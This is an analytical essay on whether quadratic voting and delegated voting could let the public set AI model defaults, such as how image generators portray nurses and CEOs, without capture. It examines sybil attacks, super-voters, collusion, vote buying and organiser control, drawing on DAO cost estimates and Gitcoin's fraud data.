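# Quadratic and Delegated Voting on AI Behaviour: Can the Public Decide Without Capture?

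## The voting methods and the ways a vote can be captured

Researchers have proposed quadratic voting and liquid democracy as ways for the public to decide how AI models behave. Quadratic voting lets people cast extra votes on the questions they care about most, but each extra vote costs more than the last. Liquid democracy lets people hand their vote to someone they trust. Both depart from the usual rule of one person, one vote, and each creates a new way for someone who wants a particular result to manipulate the vote.

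Such a vote might settle, for example, how an image model should respond when a user asks for "a nurse helping a CEO" without specifying either person's gender. The model can draw the nurse as a woman and the CEO as a man every time, or it can vary their genders from one image to the next. Some people want the picture to match the workforce, in which most nurses are women. Others object that the picture then repeats a stereotype to everyone who asks. Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2026) used this prompt in a trial of voting methods, reported in *Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making*.

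At present, the company that makes an AI model decides how it behaves. Sharma, in Penn State's *Democratic approach to challenge, improve AI tools*, called current efforts to govern AI models "largely top-down", and Google's image generation is an example. In early 2024, Google tuned its Gemini app to show a range of people when a prompt did not specify whom to show. The app also did this for prompts that did not call for a range, including historical ones, and Google turned off the generation of images of people, as its senior vice president Raghavan (2024) explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Users complained, but Google made the decisions both to set the default and to withdraw it.

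OpenAI faced the same choice a year later. Its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), a safety document for a new image generator, reported that prompts for a single unspecified person, such as "a doctor", produced men 79% of the time, down from 86% with the older DALL·E 3. OpenAI planned to make the results more varied, and wrote that its data did not point to any single "correct" balance and that its choices might not match the population of any particular region. Because the question of which balance to choose has no technical answer, it is a plausible subject for a vote.

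The default matters even though users can ask for a male nurse, because many people never specify a gender, and switching to a competitor may not help them. In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias*, Contreras (2025) gave 13 commercial models 75 gender-neutral prompts about people at work and found that the models as a group amplified occupational stereotypes.

### Where a vote would enter

Several developers now write down how their AI models should behave, in a document called a model specification. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a document with two main kinds of instruction. Hard rules hold whatever a user asks for, and mostly forbid things such as help with making a bomb. Defaults apply until a user or a business customer asks for something else. A policy on the nurse and the CEO would be a default. Any OpenAI employee can propose a change, and a group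 from several departments approves the final text. OpenAI then trains its models to follow the text and tests whether they do, though it concedes that they do not yet follow it fully.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses a specification called *Claude's Constitution* in training and describes it as the "final authority" on its vision for Claude. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a legal critique, sums up the document's answer to who decides as "Anthropic decides". It argues that such a thorough text makes questions look settled when the public should still be debating them.

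A public vote could replace the step at which employees approve the wording. An organiser would turn the disagreement into a question with a few possible answers, and people would vote. The developer would write the winning answer into its specification, train the next model on it, and check whether the model's behaviour had changed. If "vary the gender when the user leaves it open" won, it would become another default. The developer would still do everything after the count, which matters a good deal for capture.

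### Quadratic voting

In quadratic voting, each participant has a budget of credits and spends them on votes. Casting *v* votes on one option costs *v*² credits.

| Votes on one option | Total cost in credits | Cost of the last vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 |
| 10 | 100 | 19 |

Squaring makes the cost of each additional vote rise in equal steps, as the right-hand column shows. The last vote costs *v*² − (*v* − 1)², or 2*v* − 1. If each extra vote is worth *b* credits to a participant, she buys votes until the next one costs more than *b*, which happens at about *b*/2 votes. Somebody who cares four times as much therefore buys about four times as many. Other pricing rules don't keep votes proportional to how much people care. At a flat price of one credit per vote, everyone whose *b* is above 1 would spend the whole budget, and a mild preference would look the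 same as a strong one. If the cost were *v*³, a person who cared four times as much would buy only about twice as many votes.

Lalley and Weyl state in *Quadratic voting* (2018) that only a quadratic cost makes the price of a further vote rise in proportion to the votes already bought. They claim that this leads to the best outcome for the group as a whole, provided that what a vote is worth to people is proportional to what they would gain from changing the result. Much of the theoretical dispute about the method concerns that condition.

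The economist Weyl first proposed the rule in 2012, building on work from around 1980 about how to choose public goods when people have reason to misstate their wishes. In *Quadratic voting and the public good*, Posner and Weyl define it as a rule for buying votes with "some currency", which might be money. Public exercises usually give everyone the same number of credits instead, as in the definition in EA Forum's *Quadratic voting*, and the credits are worthless outside the vote. A participant facing a single yes-or-no question would then have no reason to hold any credits back, so equal budgets reveal how much people care only when several questions or options compete for the same credits.

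Under quadratic voting, five people might each have 100 credits to spend on a list of questions about a model's behaviour. Three of them mildly prefer that the model always portray nurses as women, and each spends 4 credits on that view, for 2 votes. The other two feel strongly that the model should vary how it portrays them, and each spends 64 credits, for 8 votes. Variation wins by 16 votes to 6, though it would have lost 3 to 2 under one person, one vote. Each winner then has 36 credits left, enough for at most 6 votes on any other question, while each loser can still cast 9.

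Quadratic voting is attractive for AI policy because it lets people record how strongly they feel about a question, which an ordinary ballot does not. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), a review of ten projects the company had funded, reports as one difficulty that a small group with very strong views on a question lost under majority voting.

### Liquid democracy

Liquid democracy, also called delegated voting, gives everyone one vote and lets them pass it to someone else. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla may all vote on the nurse question. Ana has no time to read about image models, so she hands her vote to Ben, who works in a hospital. Ben hands his own vote and Ana's to Carla, who studies bias in AI systems. Carla's choice then counts three times, even though Ana may never have heard of her. If Ben decides to vote after all, his choice counts twice and Carla's once.

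Carla is a delegate, a person or system that casts votes handed over by others. Unlike an elected representative, she has no fixed term or constituency. In most versions, Ana can take her vote back whenever she likes, or choose one delegate for questions about images and another for questions about medicine. Carla can also cast as many votes as people give her, with no upper limit, while a member of parliament has one vote in the chamber however large their winning margin.

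*Delegative Democracy* (Ford, 2002), an early statement of delegated voting, presented it as a way to combine direct and representative democracy. People with time and interest could take part directly, and others would keep some influence through a delegate they chose. This suits questions about AI models because the questions are numerous and often technical, and few people would want to vote on every default in a specification.

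### Four routes to capture

Capture occurs when an actor or group decides an outcome with influence far beyond its share of the people entitled to a say. Under one person, one vote, the test is fairly simple, because each person's proper share is one vote. Quadratic and delegated voting complicate the test by design, because they let one person cast several votes on the same question. In the example above, quadratic voting worked as intended when two people outvoted three, and Carla did nothing wrong by casting three votes. A lopsided count therefore does not prove capture by itself. To identify capture, one must also check whether the votes came from real people, whether those people intended their votes to be used that way, and whether the winning group had an advantage unrelated to how much its members cared.

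The crudest way to capture a vote is a sybil attack, in which one actor takes part through many accounts that pass as separate people. Any open online vote is exposed to this, but quadratic voting adds an incentive because each account's first vote on an option takes only one credit, and each further vote takes more. A hundred credits buy 10 votes on an option from one account, but 100 votes if they are spread over a hundred accounts. In liquid democracy, an attacker can have the fake accounts delegate to one real person, so that the delegated votes look like real support.

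Faking participants used to take human labour when a process asked for reasons or discussion as well as votes. AI-generated participants remove most of that labour. These are accounts whose answers, arguments or votes come from an AI system but which the organiser counts as people. An AI delegate, by contrast, is an AI system that a real person has openly authorised to vote for them. The usual proposed defence against fakes is proof of personhood, a check meant to ensure that each account belongs to one real person and that no one has two accounts. This check would not exclude AI delegates, because each one represents a real person.

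Delegation also allows capture without fake voters. A super-voter is a delegate who holds a very large number of other people's votes. Super-voters may deserve the trust they get, but a company could lobby or bribe a handful of them to get its preferred default instead of persuading thousands of voters. People who delegated long ago may not notice how their votes are being used. If a million people authorised the same AI system to vote for them, that system would also be a super-voter.

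Much of the practical experience with delegation comes from decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. A DAO is a group that governs itself by votes recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. Programs on the blockchain can carry out the decisions automatically. Most DAOs allot votes by the number of tokens a member holds, so a rich member can buy influence, and many let members delegate those votes. Power in a DAO can therefore concentrate through wealth as well as through trust, and anyone applying evidence from DAOs to a vote among equal citizens has to account for the role of wealth.

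Organised minorities of real people are harder to judge. Each member has one account and a right to vote, and getting supporters to vote is ordinary politics. It starts to become capture when hardly anyone else votes. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered American voters that suggests how this might happen. Voters of both parties wanted the public to decide the future of AI, but AI came last among 13 issues they cared about. The poll was commissioned for an advocacy group, and a ranking of issues does not predict turnout. Still, if millions of people can vote on a model's defaults and only a few thousand do, a trade association or an online fan community could decide the result.

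Quadratic voting also rewards coordination directly. Take two people with 100 credits each, one of whom cares only about image defaults and the other only about medical advice. Alone, each can cast 10 votes on the question they care about. If both agree to spend 49 credits on each question, they cast 7 votes each per question, so each question gets 14 votes, even though neither person has broken a rule or cares more than before.

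Finally, the organiser can capture the process without any votes, by choosing the question, the options and the people invited, and then deciding whether to obey the result. In the nurse-and-CEO trial, the four options were to keep the current model, to use more information about the user, to track and apply the user's preferences, and to add flags or tags to requests. Sharma and colleagues say the options came from the participants' own discussion, but none was simply to vary the gender by default, so anyone who wanted that had to choose the nearest option. In the exercise that OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes, the company selected the prompts that participants judged and later chose which of the resulting proposals to adopt.

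An organiser can also accept a result and carry it out badly, or not at all, and outsiders may struggle to tell. In 2025, OpenAI published figures on the gender its image generator gave people when the prompt didn't specify one. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, for a September 2026 model, covers sexual content, hate, violence and several other categories, but has no such figures. Without them, voters who had chosen a new default would depend on independent tests like the one Contreras ran.

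### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Four kinds of evidence bear on these routes, and each supports different conclusions. A mathematical proof shows what follows from stated assumptions. It can establish that a method picks the best option when voters are independent and each has one account, or that no delegation rule of a certain type can avoid a certain failure. It can't establish whether real voters fit those assumptions, which is usually what people dispute about quadratic voting.

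Voting records show what people did when something was at stake. Anyone can recount a DAO's votes from the blockchain and check, for instance, whether its five largest delegates could have passed a proposal alone. But the records list accounts, and one person may control several, so an undetected sybil attack looks like healthy turnout. The records also don't show how the same people would have voted under another method.

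Controlled experiments can answer that last question, because the researcher assigns people to methods at random and compares the groups. They are the best evidence on whether participants understand a method and whether it changes how they vote. But they are small, and little depends on their results. The nurse-and-CEO trial had between 18 and 27 people in each group, enough to detect a large difference but clearly too few to detect a modest one. Its result didn't affect any deployed model, so nobody had much reason to attack the vote. Such an experiment is weak evidence that a method can withstand attack, unless the researcher plays the attacker.

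Unlike most experiments, a company's own exercise is linked to a model that people use. It can document which questions the developer was willing to ask and what it changed afterwards, and there is hardly any other evidence about capture by the organiser. However, the developer also decides what to publish about the exercise. An exercise with recruited participants reveals little about fake accounts in a vote open to all, and a developer that adopts proposals it finds easy to accept has not yet shown that it would accept one it disliked.

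## What theory shows about quadratic voting among real people

The mathematical case for quadratic voting starts with one voter deciding how many votes to buy. Assume that every account belongs to one real person and, for now, that people pay for votes with money. The voter would gain *u* dollars if her side won, and she believes that each vote she casts raises its chance of winning by *p*. Buying *v* votes brings her an expected gain of *p·u·v* and costs *v*², so she chooses *v* to make

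*p·u·v* − *v*²

as large as possible. A little more voting adds *p·u* per vote to her expected gain and 2*v* per vote to her cost. She stops where the two are equal, at *v* = *p·u*/2. If everyone has the same *p* in mind, each person's votes are the same multiple of what that person stands to gain, and the side with more at stake in total wins.

Suppose three people vote on a proposal, and each thinks that a vote shifts the outcome by 0.2.

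| Voter | Value of a "yes" | Votes bought | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −10 | 1 against | 1 |
| Ben | −10 | 1 against | 1 |
| Carla | +30 | 3 in favour | 9 |

A majority opposes the proposal, but it passes the quadratic vote by 3 to 2. Carla gains 30 and the other two lose 20 between them, so passing it is better if the aim is the largest total gain. Under a price of *v*³, Ana and Ben would buy about 0.8 votes each and Carla about 1.4, and the proposal would fail. Lalley and Weyl proved in 2018 that, among smooth pricing rules under which each extra vote costs more than the last, only quadratic ones always favour the side with more at stake, whatever the voters' values and shared *p*. As the price approaches a flat rate per vote, the person who cares most decides alone. As it gets steeper without limit, everyone buys one vote, which is majority rule.

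The result depends on the voters sharing the same *p*. If Carla thought each vote moved the outcome by only 0.1, she would buy 1.5 votes and lose.

### The efficiency theorem and its conditions

Voters who think carefully about their influence will not all arrive at the same *p*. In *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, Lalley and Weyl (2014) therefore dropped that assumption and let each voter work out her influence from what the others are likely to do. Voters in their model choose between two options, and each knows her own value for them, drawn independently from one distribution that everybody knows. They pay in money, can buy fractions of a vote, and care only about their expected gain minus what they pay. Near a tie, the outcome shifts gradually from one option to the other. The model also needs each voter to have a single identity. Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026) stress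 this condition in *Concave is the New Linear* because one person with many accounts can avoid the rising price of additional votes.

Under these conditions, the inefficiency of quadratic voting tends to 0 as the number of voters *N* grows, in every equilibrium where people with the same value buy the same number of votes. Lalley and Weyl measure inefficiency on a scale from 0, when the vote always picks the option with the larger total value, to 1, when it always picks the other. In their 2018 article, they report that inefficiency usually falls in proportion to 1/*N*, so ten times as many voters means about a tenth of the inefficiency.

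The proof is long because one kind of voter does not fit the simple derivation. When one side has more at stake on average, its victory is nearly certain, so a typical voter has almost no influence and buys only a tiny fraction of a vote. But if everyone bought too little, one determined opponent could cheaply buy the election. Lalley and Weyl found that in equilibrium a large population buys just enough votes in total to deter all but the most extreme opponents. If such an "extremist" exists, they would overturn the result alone, but the chance of this shrinks as the population grows.

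Real voters rarely know how opinion is distributed. Weyl (2015), in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, studied examples in which voters are unsure of this and found a bias towards the underdog. People on the side that is expected to lose take their own view as a sign that others share it, so they think a tie is more likely than their opponents do and buy more votes. The efficiency loss never exceeded 5% in Weyl's examples. In an example based on California's 2008 referendum on gay marriage, it was 4%, compared with 47% under one person, one vote. When opinion was spread symmetrically, however, majority voting was fully efficient and quadratic voting was not.

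*Efficiency in Collective Decision-Making via Quadratic Transfers* (Eguia, Immorlica and colleagues, 2023) later relaxed other conditions, allowing for voters with limited budgets and choices among several alternatives. But its voters still make payments and value the outcome in the same units as those payments.

### What equal credits leave out

Paying with money would give rich people more influence, and Lalley and Weyl acknowledge that this may be unjust where wealth is unequal. Giving everyone equal credits avoids this, but each voter must then decide how to divide her whole budget among the questions, rather than how much money to spend on votes. If she thinks her votes are equally effective on every question, her best plan is to cast them in proportion to her stake in each, scaled so that the squares of her votes add up to her budget.

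When everyone has equal credits, quadratic voting reflects how much each person cares about one issue relative to another, but not how much each stands to gain. Suppose a voter would gain 200 from her preferred policy on medical advice and 100 from her preferred policy on images. With 100 credits, she spends 80 on medical advice and 20 on images, for about 8.9 and 4.5 votes. A person whose stakes are 2 and 1 divides the budget the same way. Three people with those small stakes could defeat her on medical advice by about 27 votes to 9, though they would gain 6 between them and she would lose 200.

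Lalley and Weyl deal with this by making two assumptions. The first is that society regards the distribution of credits as fair, in the sense that the best outcome is by definition the one with the highest total value in credits. The second is that there are many questions, each minor enough that a saved credit keeps a steady value for later votes. The fairness assumption is a moral judgement and cannot be proved. It is defensible because it gives each person's concerns the same total weight, but accepting it means giving up the promise of the greatest total gain.

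There is also less theory behind the version with credits. Casella and Sanchez (2019), in *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting. An Experiment on Four California Propositions*, noted that nobody had analysed how voters would behave in equilibrium when one budget covers several elections. The method can still be efficient if people believe that each vote they cast on a question has the same effect, however many they cast. Casella and Sanchez collected preferences and votes from 313 Californians under a simplified quadratic method and resampled them to simulate 10,000 elections. Quadratic voting did better on average than majority voting, though it sometimes let a minority win when the majority had more at stake. They measured stakes by asking each person to divide 100 points among the propositions. This gave everyone the same total stake, so the simulations could not show the kind of loss in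 the medical example.

### Coordination

When everyone has the same number of credits, two people who trade support across two questions can get about 14 votes on each instead of 10, and larger alliances gain more. Suppose *k* people have 100 credits each, and each cares about a different one of *k* questions. If they all spread their credits evenly, each spends 100/*k* credits per question, which buys 10/√*k* votes. Together they cast 10√*k* votes on each question, so four people get 20 and a hundred get 100.

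A group whose members all care only about the same question gains nothing from this, because each member already spends every credit on it. The advantage goes to alliances of people with different concerns, such as a political party or a lobby with a broad programme.

When votes cost money, a group with a single shared aim also gains by coordinating. A member who votes alone ignores the benefit her votes bring to the others. Weyl showed that a group of *M* people who take this benefit into account will buy *M* times as many votes as they would separately. In the California example, he estimated that three to seven of the most extreme voters could do serious damage if nobody suspected them.

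Weyl defends quadratic voting by arguing that colluding groups would struggle to last. Each member is tempted to buy fewer votes than she promised and leave the expense to the others, and in the same example a group would need nearly 100 members to withstand this temptation. If people expected a conspiracy, they would also think a close result more likely and buy more votes themselves. It would then take roughly a thousand colluders to do much harm, and Weyl thought the authorities would probably notice a group that large. He reached these results by approximation instead of full proof, and put his confidence at 90% or more for some and nearer 75% for others.

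Only part of this defence works when voters have equal credits. In the alliance of four, a member who secretly spends all 100 credits on her own question gets it 25 votes instead of 20, so a secret ballot gives members a reason to break the bargain. But outsiders who suspect an alliance can respond with more votes only by taking credits away from other questions they care about.

Kaplow and Kominers (2016) argue in *Who Will Vote Quadratically?* that people who vote together out of loyalty to a group can affect the result much as colluders do, without any bargain. The temptation to break ranks is a weak check on them because they are not voting for private gain.

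### Vote buying

Someone who wants more influence can also pay other people to vote her way. *DAO voting mechanism resistant to whale and collusion problems* (Tamai and Kasahara, 2024) shows that such bribery can be cheaper under quadratic voting than under linear voting, in which each token buys one vote, even though quadratic voting reduces the power of anyone with a large budget. The paper assumes that the bribe a member demands is proportional to the tokens she holds.

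In Tamai and Kasahara's example, four members hold 1, 1, 4 and 9 tokens. Linear voting gives them 15 votes in total, and the cheapest way to get a majority is to bribe the member with 9. Under quadratic voting they have 1, 1, 2 and 3 votes, so a majority is 4 out of 7, and a briber can get it from the three smaller members, who together hold only 6 tokens. Quadratic voting has shifted power to members whose support costs less. In their simulations, with a fixed number of tokens, the cost of bribery fell as membership grew under quadratic voting but stayed nearly constant under linear voting.

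In *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (2025), the effect of quadratic voting on bribery depends on whether members with small holdings care about the outcome. If they do, they will value the extra influence it gives them and ask for larger bribes. If enough of them are indifferent, quadratic voting lowers the cost of a successful bribe.

Tamai and Kasahara found no difference between the two methods when everyone holds the same number of tokens, which is good news for a public vote with equal credits. Even then, some votes are cheaper to buy than others. Suppose a participant doesn't care how a model portrays nurses and cares about only one other question. If she puts one of her 100 credits on the nurse question and the rest on the other, her votes on the one she cares about fall from 10 to about 9.95. She has little reason to refuse even a tiny payment for doing so, and eight people like her cancel out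 an opponent who spent 64 credits to cast eight votes on the nurse question.

### Voters who know more, and voters who turn up

The results so far treat voting as a way to add up preferences, but some questions about AI models have better and worse answers, such as which wording of a medical warning prevents more harm. In *Balancing Power in Decentralized Governance* (2025), Benhaim, Falk and Tsoukalas show that quadratic voting can do worse than linear voting on such questions, because the rising price of extra votes discourages the people who know most.

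In their two-voter model, suppose both voters gain 20 if the group chooses correctly, and a tie counts as a failure. One voter is right 80% of the time and the other 65%. If the weaker judge has cast one vote, the better judge can overrule him with two. That raises the chance of a correct choice by 15 percentage points, which is worth 3 to her. Two votes cost 2 under linear pricing, so she casts them. Under quadratic pricing they cost 4, so she abstains and the weaker judge decides alone. Quadratic voting also has an equilibrium in which the better judge decides, but linear voting rules out the one in which the weaker judge does.

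Charging for votes may not help at all here. Benhaim and colleagues found that, with three voters, neither pricing rule beats one person, one vote unless the best-informed voter is more reliable than the majority. Weyl was more hopeful about large populations. He argued that quadratic voting lets everyone adjust their number of votes slightly to reflect what they know, whereas majority voting uses only the information of people who are close to undecided. He supported this with a constructed example but had no general result.

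Kaplow and Kominers raise the more basic problem that the efficiency theorem assumes everyone votes. Suppose a voter would gain $10,000 from a result and has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding it. Her vote is worth one cent to her, far less than the trouble of casting it. Her incentive is even weaker under quadratic voting. By the formula above, she would buy only 1/200 of a vote, for a net gain of 0.0025 cents.

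People who vote in large elections must therefore have other reasons, such as a sense of duty or loyalty to a group. Kaplow and Kominers expect those reasons to also affect how many votes people buy. Someone who rounds up to one whole vote, which costs a dollar, counts as much as 200 people who followed the formula. As these votes accumulate, the chance of deciding the result falls, so people who still follow the formula buy even fewer. The outcome could be close to that of one person, one vote.

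Weyl considered voters who overestimate their influence or enjoy expressing a view. He found that their extra votes can even help, because an extremist must then buy more votes to overturn the result. His analysis assumes, however, that these tendencies are unrelated to what people want from the vote. If one side has a more enthusiastic community, the extra votes favour that side.

Equal credits remove the problem of tiny purchases but not the problem of who takes part. In *On the Representativeness of Voter Turnout* (2020), Kaplow and Kominers model elections in which people vote only because of the burdens and rewards of voting itself. If these burdens and rewards are unrelated to people's preferences, even a low turnout gives a representative result. If they are related, the voters can differ from the population in any way, and a higher turnout does not reliably fix this.

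### Which conditions a vote on AI behaviour would meet

Nobody would pay to vote on a model specification, so the theorem about large populations does not cover such a vote. Lalley and Weyl's argument for credits comes closer to covering it, but requires that saved credits keep their value. A single ballot on which unused credits expire would not meet this condition. A specification contains many defaults, most of them minor, and a developer could roughly meet the condition by holding regular votes and letting people save credits between them.

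Other conditions look harder to meet. Views on how a model should portray men and women tend to follow political and social groups, so they are not independent of one another. Many questions have more than two reasonable answers. Participants would also need similar ideas about how much a vote can achieve on each question. Someone who believes the image question is already settled will spend her credits elsewhere, however strongly she feels about it, and the organiser will mistake this for indifference. Lalley and Weyl themselves called political uses of the method "far more speculative" than its use in surveys, and advised more small-scale experiments first.

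Even if all these conditions held, the vote would add up only the gains and losses of those who take part. A clause on medical advice also affects patients whose relatives consult a chatbot for them, and a clause on images affects people who see the pictures without using the model. *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) proposes that, before a quadratic vote, participants bet on how each option would affect people outside the vote. The organiser then counts the resulting estimates alongside the voters' preferences. The bets can be settled only if the outcome is measurable. A developer could perhaps track how often people come to harm after following a model's medical advice, but it is much less clear how it would measure the effect of a stereotyped picture on the people who see it.

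## Fake accounts under quadratic voting

The gain from extra accounts under quadratic voting depends on where the credits come from. In a DAO, votes usually come from tokens members have bought, so a member who opens more accounts can only divide the same holding among them. In a public consultation, the organiser gives credits to everyone who registers, so each extra account brings more credits.

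### Splitting one budget

A DAO that adopts quadratic voting typically gives an account with *w* tokens √*w* votes, the inverse of the usual rule that *v* votes cost *v*² credits. A member with 10,000 tokens in one account has 100 votes. If she divides the tokens evenly among *n* accounts, each account has 100/√*n* votes, for a total of 100√*n*. Four accounts double her votes, and a hundred accounts multiply them by ten.

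If accounts are free, she can keep splitting her tokens among more of them without limit. Defenders of the method reply that blockchains charge a fee for each transaction, so she has to pay to move tokens into each account and again to vote from it. Bennett and colleagues at Circle Research examined this defence mathematically. Their attacker starts with *a* tokens, spends *p* of them on preparing the attack, and pays *c* tokens in fees for each account.

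They first show that she should put the same amount in every account. Two accounts that hold 1 and 9 tokens give her 1 + 3 = 4 votes, while two that hold 5 each give her about 4.5. Each further token in an account adds fewer votes than the one before, so moving tokens from a fuller account to an emptier one gains votes until the two are equal.

She then has to choose how much each account should hold. An account with *w* tokens uses up *w* + *c* of her budget, so she can afford (*a* − *p*)/(*w* + *c*) accounts. Her total number of votes is

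(*a* − *p*) · √*w* / (*w* + *c*).

If she puts very little money in each account, most of her money goes on fees. If she puts in a lot, she pays the rising price she was trying to avoid. Suppose she has 10,000 tokens, each account costs 1 token in fees, and preparation is free.

| Tokens in each account | Number of accounts | Votes per account | Total votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8,000 | 0.5 | 4,000 |
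| 1 | 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 2 | 4,000 |
| 9 | 1,000 | 3 | 3,000 |

The best size is *w* = *c*, at which half of the budget goes on fees and half stays in the accounts. With that value in the formula, the most votes she can get is

*V*\* = (*a* − *p*)/(2√*c*).

Here, 5,000 accounts cast 5,000 votes, while an honest member with the same tokens in one account casts 100.

In this formula, *a* is no longer under a square root, so an attacker who doubles her tokens also doubles her votes, while an honest member who doubles hers gets only about 1.4 times as many. With a million tokens, the honest member would have 1,000 votes and the attacker 500,000. DAOs consider quadratic voting because they want to limit the power of the members with the most tokens, but those members gain the most from splitting their tokens across fake accounts.

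Higher fees reduce the number of votes the attacker gets per token, but her votes still grow in proportion to her budget. If the fee rises from 1 token to 4, she gets 2,500 votes instead of 5,000, and doubling her budget still doubles her votes. A minimum balance has the same effect. If every account must hold at least 9 tokens, her best option is the last row of the table, which gives her 3,000 votes, or 0.3 per token instead of 0.5. Bennett and colleagues prove that this holds for any rule that counts only the tokens in each account, as long as an account of some size gets a vote, because the number of accounts of that size the attacker can fill grows in proportion to her budget.

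A DAO could also demand a refundable deposit for each account, or require members to hold tokens for months before voting. An attacker who plans ahead can meet both conditions. A fee that rose with each account a person opened could stop her, but the DAO would have to know which accounts were hers to charge it.

### What the attack would cost in five DAOs

Bennett and colleagues estimated the cost of the attack for 50 past proposals, the ten most recent in each of five DAOs as of April 2026. The DAOs were ENS, which runs a naming system for blockchain addresses; Compound, a lending service; Uniswap, an exchange; and Arbitrum and ZKsync, networks that handle transactions for the Ethereum blockchain more cheaply. For each proposal, the researchers added up the votes that all participants would have had under a quadratic rule, then calculated what an attacker would have had to spend on tokens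 and fees to match that total, at the prices of the time.

| DAO | Average cost under linear voting | Average cost under quadratic voting | Times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENS | $9.7 million | $6,600 | 1,472 |
| Compound | $11.6 million | $6,400 | 1,820 |
| ZKsync | $40.7 million | $34,700 | 1,172 |
| Arbitrum | $72.2 million | $24,000 | 3,006 |
| Uniswap | $302.6 million | $74,900 | 4,039 |

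On Uniswap, about $75,000 split across fake accounts would have bought the votes needed under quadratic voting, compared with $303 million under linear voting. Nearly all of the saving comes from the extra accounts, since the same $75,000 in a single account would have bought 0.38% of the votes needed.

These figures are calculations on past votes, and nobody carried out the attacks. They also assume that honest members would not turn out in greater numbers to stop an attack, although typically only about 5% of a DAO's tokens take part in a vote. Higher turnout would raise the attacker's cost only in proportion to the votes against her. If the honest vote on Uniswap grew tenfold, she would need about $750,000, still about 400 times less than under linear voting.

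The recount may overstate the discount for another reason. It takes the square root of each voting address's total, but one address may belong to a delegate who votes with many people's tokens. Counting those people separately would give the honest side more votes and make the attack more expensive. Large holders could also defend themselves by splitting their tokens across several addresses. If everyone did this, the DAO would be back to counting tokens, but with more fees.

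*DAO Decentralization* (2023) points out that the usual measures of how widely power is spread in a DAO ignore links between accounts, so they would not reveal such splitting.

Bennett and colleagues suggest requiring a proposal to pass a second vote in which every token counts equally. An attacker who had captured the quadratic vote would still have to pay the full linear price to win the second. A public consultation with free credits has no comparable second vote, because its participants have bought nothing.

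### When every account brings new credits

Suppose a developer puts 25 clauses of its model specification to a public vote and gives each participant 100 credits. A real voter with views on all of them spends 4 credits on each clause, which buys 2 votes. An attacker can put all 100 of a fake account's credits on the one clause she wants to change, which buys 10 votes. On that clause, 200 fake accounts cast 2,000 votes, as many as 1,000 real voters. If the developer gave everyone one vote on each clause instead, the attacker would need 1,000 fake accounts to match those 1,000 voters.

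So quadratic voting cuts the number of fake accounts needed to attack a single clause to a fifth. An attacker who wants to rewrite the whole document loses this advantage, because she has to spread her credits as the real voters do. To match 1,000 real voters, she needs 400 accounts for four clauses and 1,000 for all 25, the same as under one person, one vote. But many likely attackers have narrow aims. A company that sells food supplements, for example, might care only about the clause on medical advice.

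An attacker's advantage grows with the length of the ballot. If real voters spread 100 credits evenly over *m* clauses, they each cast 10/√*m* votes per clause. A fake account that spends all 100 credits on one clause casts 10 votes there, as many as √*m* real voters. On a ballot with 100 clauses, one fake account therefore counts as much as ten real voters on the clause it targets.

She would rarely have to match all the real voters, since they disagree with one another. If 550 of them favour a clause, 450 oppose it, and each casts 2 votes, the majority leads by 200 votes. She could overturn that result with 21 fake accounts under quadratic voting, compared with 101 under one person, one vote.

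Letting people save credits would bring the vote closer to the theory, but it would also make fake accounts more powerful. A fake account that spent nothing for ten rounds would have 1,000 credits, enough for nearly 32 votes on a single clause. Sixty-four such accounts would match the 1,000 real voters.

An organiser could limit how many votes anyone may cast on one clause. With a limit of 4, the attacker would need 500 accounts instead of 200. But the limit would also bind real participants who care about one clause far more than the rest, and these are the people quadratic voting should help. Without the limit, a participant who puts all her credits on one clause casts 10 votes, as each fake account does, so her ballot looks the same as a fake one.

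The only expense in this attack is the accounts, and software can run a great many of them. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, or nearly 90 agents for each known person, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). Moltbook is meant for AI agents, so this ratio doesn't measure fraud, but it gives an idea of how many accounts one person can operate.

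### Gitcoin's search for fake accounts

Gitcoin, a platform that raises money for open-source software and similar projects, has published figures on fake accounts for several years. It uses a method related to quadratic voting, called quadratic funding, in which people donate to projects and a central pool adds a subsidy. To find a project's total funding, Gitcoin takes the square root of each donation, adds the roots, and squares the sum. It then scales the subsidies to fit the pool.

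If one person gives a project $100, the formula yields $100, so the project gets no subsidy. If she gives the same $100 through a hundred accounts, at $1 each, the formula yields $10,000 before scaling. Splitting a donation over *n* accounts multiplies the result by *n*, while splitting tokens in a quadratic vote multiplies the votes by only √*n*. Gitcoin also pays out real money, so its record comes from a setting that rewards fake accounts unusually well.

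Gitcoin's *GR14 Governance Brief* describes how its fraud team looked for fake accounts in the fourteenth funding round. Reviewers examined random samples of accounts and labelled those that seemed fake. Analysts wrote rules to catch suspicious patterns, such as a long series of donations to the same project. A machine-learning model, checked against the reviewers' labels, then searched the remaining accounts. Gitcoin ignored flagged accounts when it calculated the subsidies.

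From the samples, the team estimated that fakes made up 6.4% of accounts in round 11, 16.4% in round 12, 14.1% in round 13 and 22.1% in round 14. The early estimates were rough. Bernardineli (2021), in *Sybil Report on Gitcoin Grants Rounds 12*, put the rise between rounds 11 and 12 at 2.6 times, with a range from 1.6 to 5.1. All the figures also rest on the reviewers' judgement, so a fake good enough to fool a reviewer would count as a real person.

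Identifying the fake accounts was even harder than estimating their number. In round 14, the team flagged 16,073 of 44,886 accounts, although its own estimate implied only about 9,900 fakes. If that estimate was right, at least 6,000 of the flagged accounts belonged to real people. Gitcoin partly blamed a cut in human reviews from 12,000 to 3,000, which had saved it $10,000 to $15,000. In round 13, the team had flagged too few accounts, about 84 for every 100 estimated fakes. Even so, Gitcoin calculated that the flags in round 14 kept $879,000, about a quarter of the total, from going to the wrong projects.

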